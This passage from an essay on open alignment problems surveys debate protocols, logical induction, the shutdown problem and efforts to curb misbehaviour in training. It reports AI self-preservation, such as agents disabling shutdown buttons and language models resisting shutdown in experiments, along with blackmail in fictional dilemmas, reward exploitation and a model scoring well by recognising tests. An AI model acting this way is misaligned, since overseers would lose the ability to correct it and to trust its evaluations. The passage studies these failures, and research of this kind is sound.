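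Unlike the builder's game, the work on random networks can be scored. Researchers can compare an estimate with the average of a very large sample (Wu and colleagues used 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion) to see whether a change improved it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned this into a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* welcomes the use of language models and says that some of ARC's core problems now seem open to steady improvement on well-defined measures. It also warns that contestants could cheat by tampering with the tool that counts their computation. The second phase, which used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, closed on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

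Researchers can therefore get partial feedback on a problem that ARC hopes will lead to the one it cares about. This is an improvement, but a better score on random networks is progress towards eliciting knowledge only if ARC has split the problem correctly. Checking estimates will also get harder as the work advances. No sample would be big enough to confirm an estimate for a very rare event in a large model, so people would have to rely on the method's record with more common events.

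Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for research of this kind.

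### Debate, and arguments nobody can refute

Another system can be set against the one being supervised, as an alternative to looking inside it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate each other, with a person as judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a program. One debater writes the code and the other looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing through it, and the critic disputes a step that calls library code. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that a different version is installed. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

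Debate could let a person judge a very long calculation by checking one step. Suppose one debater claims to know the result of a calculation with 1,048,576 steps. It also states what the calculation had produced at the halfway point, which splits the claim in two. The other debater picks the half it thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and the human judge checks it. If the second debater can always tell which half contains the error, a false claim always loses.

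But the critic can't always tell which step is flawed. The original theory assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a problem that arises without it, *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would amount to breaking RSA. The critic can only guess which range contains a factor. If the dishonest debater splits the disputed range into ten again each round, the critic's chance of guessing right in all of the first six rounds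 is one in a million.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, so the trick is easy to use. The judge can't reject every argument of this form, because the same ten claims would be true of a number that really was prime. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments.

In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras found a way around it that avoids repeated splitting. Debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. For the program, this would mean documentation that answered every plausible objection in advance, which gives up most of the saving that made debate attractive.

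### Letting the critic be unsure

The 2025 protocol keeps the splitting but gives the critic an easier job. One system, the *prover*, answers a question and splits it into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, doesn't have to find the false subclaim. It only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then chooses a subclaim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the next question, and in the last round a person settles it. Leaving aside a weight that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in each round is

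s × (z − p)

where p is the estimator's probability and s is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". In the last round, z is 1 if the person judges the claim true and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, z comes from the probabilities that the estimator gives to the next set of subclaims, so it tests whether the estimator is consistent. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a starting reward if the estimator considers its answer likely.

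This deals with the huge number as follows. The estimator runs the quick test and gives the claim that the number is prime a probability of zero. It then reports that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so every "no factor here" claim has a 90% chance of being true. These answers are consistent, because the ten claims are never all true together. If the prover picks a range at random and states that 90% is too low, its average reward, if the truth about that range came out at once, would be

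0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0

The prover could do better only if it knew something about where the factor is. The dishonest debater's trick depended on the flaw being hidden from both sides, which no longer gives it an advantage.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer all the subclaims and splits the question in a *stable* way. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator limits the average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than an honest one could.

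Suppose each subclaim's answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong. The split is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because any single error can make the conclusion wrong.

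With d rounds, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal, so a lower ρ means fewer debates. For six rounds and ρ = 4, that is about 4,000, compared with a million when a critic guesses among ten subclaims each time. If the only available splits are unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. The protocol then rejects a correct answer, but it doesn't lead its users to believe a false one.

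### What the theorem takes for granted

The new protocol removed a specific obstacle, which researchers can check because the result is a theorem. Finding the idea was a construction problem, but getting the proof right also meant avoiding errors. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because the definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of its probability taken alone. Three more researchers found the mistake, corrected it and joined as authors. The acknowledgements also thank Lean, a proof assistant, for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

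The theorem also does not yet provide a training method. It shows that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would build one, but nobody can run the procedure because it requires the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds such an estimator. The estimator may also be large, since the proof's upper limit on its size includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, although a practical estimator might be much smaller than the limit.

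The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. If its conditions hold and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly, but the judge can't always tell who is right in a particular debate. This makes the guarantee less helpful for a very important question that comes up only once, such as whether to deploy a certain model.

Researchers get better partial feedback on debate than on the vault problem. Each protocol since 2018 has dropped an assumption or widened the range of questions that debate can handle, and mathematicians can check whether a new one does. During training, developers could watch the prover's average reward, which should stay below a known level if the prover can't find stable arguments with answerable subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report some positive signs from earlier experiments in which language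 models acted as both debaters and judges. A full solution would need a protocol with a proof, and evidence that its assumptions hold for real models and judges.

The hardest assumption to check is that people judge the last round correctly. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle whose answers count as the truth. This is reasonable for a question about a library's version number. But a debate about whether a model is safe might depend on whether a result from a small model applies to a large one, the kind of fuzzy question on which Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be systematically wrong. Both debaters would then learn to argue towards the human mistake, and the rewards would not reveal it. Small errors can also grow from one level to the next. If people are wrong about 1% of final subclaims and ρ is 4, stability alone allows an error of up to 4% one level up, 16% two levels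 up and 64% three levels up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in subclaims. They suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for fuzzier ones. People would then judge only the fuzzy questions, where their mistakes are hardest to detect.

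Even a perfect debate protocol might not reveal what happened to a diamond kept in a vault. Christiano and colleagues considered a vault owner whose AI assistants were trained by debate or a similar method, and assumed that the assistants were honest and worked as intended. Their counterexample is that training may produce knowledge faster than anyone can explain it. They think a model that could both predict a protein's shape and explain why it folds that way might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Similarly, a model that predicts events in the vault might correctly forecast a theft using concepts that no debater could, with a reasonable amount of computation, break down into claims a person could judge.

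## Definitions and designs still sought in the theory of agents

Christiano and colleagues had no formal definition of knowing when they looked for ways to get a model to report what it knows. Researchers who mathematically study agents, meaning anything that forms beliefs and chooses actions, also often start with only an informal idea of how an ideal agent should reason or behave. They then have to find both a precise version of that idea and something that satisfies it, as they have for one old question about probability.

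### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

A person who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can sensibly say there is a ten per cent chance that it is a 7, but standard probability theory doesn't allow that answer. Under the theory, a claim must be at least as likely as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that it is, so a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the reasoner has to give the claim a probability of zero. The theory deals well with uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin landed, but it can't represent uncertainty about the result of an unfinished calculation.

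The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950. Over the following decades, philosophers and computer scientists proposed many properties that a good reasoner with limited time should have. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) list 17 of them and say that a major obstacle was that nobody was sure what would count as a satisfactory solution.

Their solution starts from a traditional argument for probability theory. If someone's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer them bets that each look fair but together lose money whatever happens. Nobody can be safe from every such bookmaker without knowing all of mathematics, since a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can always win a bet on it. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues found one by limiting the bookmaker as well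 as the reasoner.

"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%, and the reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. A slow process publishes new theorems day by day. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. "Possible" covers every combination of true and false statements that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if no trader can exploit the market with a strategy computable in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

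For example, suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears, every further share costs 50 cents and pays $1, so the trader's profit has no limit. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If a new theorem shows that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

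The criterion is hard to meet because the prices have to allow for trades that depend on the prices. For example, a statement may amount to "my price is below 50 cents". Traders would buy it at 40 cents, where it is true, and sell it at 60 cents, where it is false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they could profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. For many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices at which the trader makes no trades, except perhaps buying at $1 or selling at $0, which can't make a profit.

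The algorithm searches for such prices by brute force and stops when they are close enough that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds $1. To deal with every trader at once, the algorithm works through a list of all polynomial-time strategies, adding more of them each day. It gives them budgets, so that none can lose without limit, and combines their trades as if they belonged to one firm. If any strategy could exploit the market, the firm could too. The algorithm sets prices that the firm can't exploit, so no strategy can exploit them.

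Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of the 17 requirements, that a computer can run it and that efficient traders can't exploit it, and ten more followed from these. For instance, every price eventually settles, because a trader could profit without limit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents. If a quick program can generate a series of theorems that get harder and harder to prove, the market eventually prices each one near $1 long before its proof appears. And if the digits of π really are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

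This result consists of definitions and proofs, so anyone with the training could check it without running an experiment or waiting to see how the algorithm performed. The proofs don't show that the criterion is the right account of good reasoning, but it is encouraging that ten properties people had wanted for separate reasons all follow from it. The algorithm fails three of the other five requirements, and it is unclear how well it does on the last two. It also uses its resources so badly that Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

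### A button that an agent leaves alone

The shutdown problem has no comparable solution. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. Almost any such function gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can usually achieve more by staying on. Soares and colleagues ask for a utility function that meets five requirements:

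1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but it is hard to get the size of the reward right. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from its normal work and 1 point from shutting down on request. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the button, and the agent can disable it at a cost of 5 points. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is

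0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 1 = 70.3

The agent disables the button because doing so earns it 95 points. If shutting down earned 200 points instead, the agent would try to press the button itself.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation when someone does:

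(expected score if nobody presses) − (expected score for shutting down)

Here the compensation is 100 − 1 = 99. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (1 + 99) = 100, while disabling it is still worth 95, so the agent leaves the button alone. It would gain nothing by pressing it.

However, such an agent has no reason to make the things it builds obey shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery, where making the machines stop on command would lower its score by 0.1 and shutting down while the machines keep running scores −1,000. The compensation then grows to 100 + 1,000 = 1,100, which brings the total back to 100. Safe software would score only 99.9, so the agent writes the unsafe kind. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the compensation grows with it.

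The agent may also want its button pressed after bad news. In an example from Soares and colleagues, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score if the button isn't pressed is 10. The compensation makes the other case worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. By the same reasoning, it would remove any device that pressed the button after good news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might do something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press it.

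### Which assumption to drop

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems to identify which assumptions lead agents to interfere with their shutdown buttons. The first covers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. If six conditions hold, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will always try to stop people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers it pressed will always try to get it pressed. Most of the conditions are mild, such as that the agent thinks one step ahead. The most questionable is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences.

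The second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. It assumes *completeness*: for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent finds between 0 and 5 facts in a run that is either short or long. A useful agent should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 4 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 5 facts in a short run to 2 in a long one. Each long run can therefore tie with at most one short run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

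The third theorem concerns how much an agent would give up to tamper. An agent that cares only about facts, and is patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today, would give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. A more patient agent would give up more, so people can't count on the sacrifice being large enough to deter tampering.

People can be sure that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone only if they are sure that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly train a useful agent to violate and whose violation would clearly keep the agent safe, but was already looking into one of them, completeness. People often have incomplete preferences. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be torn after learning that the law job pays £100 a year more than they thought.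 If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have led them to choose law.

This led to a proposal to train agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, but ordinary preferences between runs of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still look for as many facts as it could, but it wouldn't give up anything to make its run longer or shorter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and proposes that an agent's preferences about shutdown and about its work shouldn't depend on each other.

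*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button made the game longer. They wanted the agents to choose each game length equally often and, whatever the length, to collect as many coins as they could. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent always lengthens the game and gets 10, but one with incomplete preferences chooses at random and averages 5.5. As Cullen and colleagues acknowledge, their measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score, because it compares each with the best possible result for the length of game it played. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since they are trying to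 prevent agents from always acting to keep themselves running, but an agent that ignores good reasons for staying on is less useful.

Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem describes the situation people worry about. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares what people want would prefer not to ignore it. Thornley anticipates part of this, arguing that developers couldn't be confident they had trained a general dislike of tampering, because an agent that has learned not to block its shutdown button might still build a decoy or give in to a large enough temptation. Soares and colleagues point out that caring about people isn't enough if the agent has the wrong idea of what that means. An agent that tries to maximise human satisfaction might learn which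 drugs satisfy people most, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time and o3 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. In another team's tests of three leading models, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. These results suggest that ordinary training and clear requests do much to prevent resistance, at least in harmless exercises, but they don't provide the guarantee theorists want.

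### Putting obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five goals, in order of importance: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The goals are weighted so that an agent loses more by disobeying than it could gain. For example, if the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score runs from −1 to 1, an agent that acts without approval loses 14 points on the most important goal. It could gain at most 13 points on the others: 8 on truthfulness, 3 on avoiding irreversible effects and 2 on the task. It can't gain anything on the off switch, because waiting already earns full marks there. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth and leave the switch alone.

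An agent like this is less useful because it has to ask before doing anything, and people have to refuse at the right moments. Developers also have to measure each goal. Nayebi regards this as an ordinary machine-learning problem, but notes that current measures of truthfulness and side effects work for conversations of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), and that agents working for hours will need better ones. The guarantee for learned goals depends on the largest error across all possible situations. A measure of truthfulness may be accurate on average but badly wrong in a few cases, and an agent that maximises its score has a reason to find those cases. Soares and colleagues objected similarly to penalties for deception, comparing them to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

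Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds, but the conditions are very restrictive. Each of three safety margins has to exceed

2M × γ / (1 − γ)

where M is the sum of the five weights, with the last multiplied by the largest possible task score, and γ is how much the agent values a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while M is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. By Thornley's argument about patience, an agent that cares so little about the next round would be of little use. Even with γ at 0.1, the errors over ten rounds have to be less than about a billionth of the safety margins for the theorem to give any assurance. A better proof might remove these limits. They are at least easy to find, because anyone can check them with a few lines of algebra.

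*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), by contrast, drops the rule against causing shutdown. It proposes agents whose goal is to shut down, so that one that escaped human control would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Such an agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, though the paper argues that this problem isn't so serious.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that provably meet all five requirements and a sixth that it adds. But it also describes an agent that provably meets the requirements and is still less corrigible, or open to correction, than people would want.

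| Proposal | What it gives up or weakens |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Successors that obey shutdown commands, and having no incentive to cause or prevent a press |
| Incomplete preferences | Competent pursuit of the normal goal, when that takes a longer run |
| Nayebi's ranked goals | Competent pursuit of the normal goal, since every action needs approval |
| *Shutdown-seeking AI* | Having no incentive to cause shutdown |
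| *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* | None of the five requirements, but meeting them turns out not to be enough |

### Finding human concepts in a machine's model

These designs also assume that developers can tell the agent what counts as a button, a person or a shutdown. Even "shut down" is hard to specify, because an agent controlling heavy machinery might endanger people nearby by stopping at once. A trained model may represent the world in concepts unlike human ones, which is partly why its latent knowledge is hard to elicit. John Wentworth and David Lorell therefore look for concepts that any good model of the same world would share.

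Their candidates are *natural latents*. A latent is something that a reasoner infers instead of observing directly. *Natural Latents* (2025) defines a latent as natural if it meets two conditions. First, it must account for everything that two parts of the data have in common, so that someone who knew it could learn nothing more about one part from the other. Second, a reasoner must be able to work it out from either part alone.

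For example, suppose someone tosses a biased coin 2,000 times and records the results in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias approximately meets both conditions. If someone already knows the bias, the first batch doesn't help them predict the second, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. The exact number of heads in the first batch isn't a natural latent, because nobody could work it out from the second batch.

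Suppose two agents make the same predictions about the data but explain them with different latents. If one agent's latent is natural, and the other agent's latents fully explain how the parts of the data are related, then the second agent can express the first agent's latent in its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. Someone still has to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and *Natural Latents* calls its conditions "a first step". It is also unclear whether the concepts that matter most for safety, such as harm or consent, meet those conditions.

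### What is missing

Researchers on these problems may lack a definition, a precise statement of what would count as a solution. They may have a definition but lack an object that satisfies it, such as an algorithm or a utility function. Or they may have both but lack an implementation, a way to make real systems satisfy the definition and to prove that they do.

In 1976 Diffie and Hellman defined a public-key system but had no example of one. The definition for the problem of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements came 66 years after Good's work. Garrabrant and colleagues published it with an algorithm, which still has no practical implementation. Wentworth and Lorell have defined natural latents and proved a theorem about them, but developers need a way to find them inside a trained network.

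Researchers have proposed several designs for solving the shutdown problem and made a small start on implementation in grid worlds, but they don't agree on how to define the problem. Thornley requires that an agent never try to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement, because it might be good for an agent heading towards catastrophe to encourage people to stop it. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements if the agent's world includes a way to rewrite its own rewards, whereas *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* proves that its agents do meet them. Both results can be right only if they formalize the requirements differently.

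A missing definition is the hardest of the three to search for. Once people have a definition, they can use it to check any number of candidate objects, but they have no such checker when looking for the definition itself. If a machine produced a million definitions of corrigibility, people would still have to argue about which were right. The formulas for searching depend on what share of candidates are right and how many wrong ones get past the checker, and neither number is defined until someone has settled what "right" means.

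Researchers use lists of requirements as a substitute, and these rule out some bad candidates. But a list can be impossible to satisfy. Three of the 17 requirements for reasoning about mathematics contradict one another, so nothing could meet them all. A list can also be too weak, as the five shutdown requirements are, or leave an important question open. Soares and colleagues couldn't say how much effort an agent should put into making its successors obey shutdown commands. If there were no limit, the agent might waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

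People can also judge a definition by its consequences, as with the ten properties that followed from the logical induction criterion. But they must first write the definition and work out its consequences, so this test gives little help in finding a definition. The test can also miss a flaw. If researchers adopt a subtly wrong definition of safe shutdown, a proof assistant will still accept every correct proof that a design satisfies it.

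## Sorting the open problems

Some alignment problems do not even have a definition. For others, people already use methods regularly, and the danger is a mistake that nobody catches. The table sorts ten open problems by whether a candidate method exists, how people would recognise a solution, whether researchers get partial feedback, and what harm an unnoticed error would do. The last column gives a judgement of the main difficulty.

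| Problem | Candidate method? | How would people recognise a solution? | Partial feedback? | Cost of an unnoticed error | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety assessment | Yes | Its risk estimates turn out to be calibrated, perhaps only after deployment | Little | A laboratory deploys a dangerous model | Avoiding errors |
| Evaluation design | Yes | The test catches real misbehaviour as well as planted misbehaviour | Some, from planted misbehaviour | A dangerous model passes | Avoiding errors, increasingly both |
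| Screening training data | Yes | Nothing unwanted remains, which is hard to confirm | Yes, from planted documents | Later test results mislead people | Avoiding errors |
| Reward design | Yes, for work that people or programs can check | Models that earn high rewards also do well under independent checks | Yes, for the same work | The model learns to cheat, perhaps elsewhere too | Both |
| Control over how training generalises | Several that help | Researchers correctly predict behaviour in new situations | Yes, from tests kept out of training | The model behaves well only where people test it | Both |
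| Interpretability | For some questions, but not for whole networks | Explanations predict what happens when researchers alter the network | Yes | People miss a hidden motive | Construction, for whole networks |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | None without a known counterexample | Unclear, without a formal definition of knowing | Some, on current models | People believe a false report | Construction |
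| Debate | A protocol, but no proven training method | A proof, and evidence that its assumptions hold | Yes | The judge accepts a false claim | Construction |
| The shutdown problem | Several, each with a drawback | Researchers disagree about the definition | Some, in toy worlds | An agent resists shutdown when it matters | Construction |
| Which values to aim at | Many proposals | No agreed test | Very little | AI competently pursues the wrong aim | Construction, starting with a definition |

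### Disputed entries

Safety assessment could count as a construction problem, since Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody has a satisfactory way to combine evidence that shares assumptions. But companies write assessments and act on them anyway, and it is hard to tell whether an assessment has combined its evidence well or badly.

Reward design requires both avoiding errors and finding a hard-to-find idea. For work that a person or program can check, developers know how to write a reward, and the usual mistake is to leave a loophole. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that when models learned to exploit rewards in real training environments, they also became badly misaligned more generally. Developers don't yet know what to reward in work that nobody can check.

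Interpretability covers at least two problems: answering particular questions about what happens inside a network, which researchers can already do in some cases, and explaining a whole large network, which nobody can do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announces a similar change at Anthropic, towards work that should help safety within 18 months. These decisions show where two leading teams expect results soon, but they don't show that a full explanation is out of reach. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who examined one model and concluded that about 90% of its neurons had one main job. If that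 holds generally, explaining whole networks may be much easier than researchers assumed, though Africa calls it a working hypothesis.

There is now a partly successful tool for eliciting latent knowledge. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

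This training rewards descriptions for being useful but doesn't directly reward them for being true, so the two copies could in principle communicate in code. ARC raised this objection to a similar contest entry. The problem doesn't seem to have ruined the tool so far, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by other methods. Eliciting latent knowledge is still a construction problem by the worst-case standard of Christiano and his co-authors, but someone who only wants a tool for current models could reasonably enter it as "both".

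Whether the shutdown problem needs a hard-to-find idea also depends on the standard a solution must meet. Clear requests already work on most current models, so an engineer might treat the problem as a matter of careful instructions and testing, but a theorist wants a guarantee. Debate remains a construction problem until somebody turns its theorem into a training method.

Choosing an AI's values is the hardest problem to sort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Training on human writing has since given models much of that understanding. But a model can understand many conflicting values, and someone still has to choose among them. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and anyone could write a different one. People can find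 contradictions in such a document or object to its consequences, but they have no agreed test for whether it is right. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) separates the task of controlling an AI's motivations from that of building AI that can do "human-like philosophy", and choosing values may need some of that philosophy.

### Problems that change kind

A good metric or a precise specification can turn a search for an idea into measured improvement, but routine work can become a search again when someone finds a new flaw. Both changes have happened in work on controlling how training generalises.

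Developers can train a model in only a limited number of situations, but they want it to behave well in all the others, including those where it could do serious harm. They can't measure this directly in situations where they can't judge what the model does. Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. But if those tests don't measure honesty well, neither will the experiments it learns to design.

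In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from an organisation's emails that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had several theories about the cause, including that its safety training may have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or that training for other abilities may have encouraged it.

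In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) now mostly blame a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of ordinary chats where the model had no tools. They think that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from human writing, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that when they gave the AI in one dilemma a name other than Claude, it misbehaved much more often.

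Researchers tested remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of dilemma, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. Its average rate of misbehaviour was 22% at first. The obvious remedy, training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

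A quite different set of examples, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, did equally well with about 1/28 as much data. The most important step in preparing these examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents resembled the test. The benefit of training on the constitution also persisted through later reinforcement learning.

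Nobody can score the goal "make the model good for the right reasons". But Kutasov and colleagues had a misbehaviour rate to measure and a constitution to aim at, so they could try one dataset after another and keep what worked. Neither the metric nor the specification was very precise, but together they were good enough for choosing datasets.

The largest set of dilemmas and the set of advice looked about equally good by misbehaviour rate alone. Only a broader audit showed that the model trained on advice did best, and that training on dilemmas like the tests had not made models better behaved in general. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found something similar in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where AI agents worked on other failures. Methods carried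 over to new tests when the agents tuned them on several benchmarks, but not when they tuned them on just one.

Training examples can also fail to determine a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. Developers can use this effect to shape a model's values, but it also means that they can't tell from the alignment examples alone what a model has learned.

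Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a solved problem can reopen. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the tests, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. A further problem, described by Nanda and colleagues, is that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests largely because it had become better at recognising them. When interpretability researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

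Until then, designing such a test had mostly meant writing a realistic scenario and checking it for mistakes. Now designers also need a way to test a model that recognizes it is being tested. Nobody has a fully reliable method, though Anthropic's researchers happened to have a partial remedy. The table therefore lists evaluation design as a problem that increasingly needs both a hard-to-find idea and the avoidance of errors.

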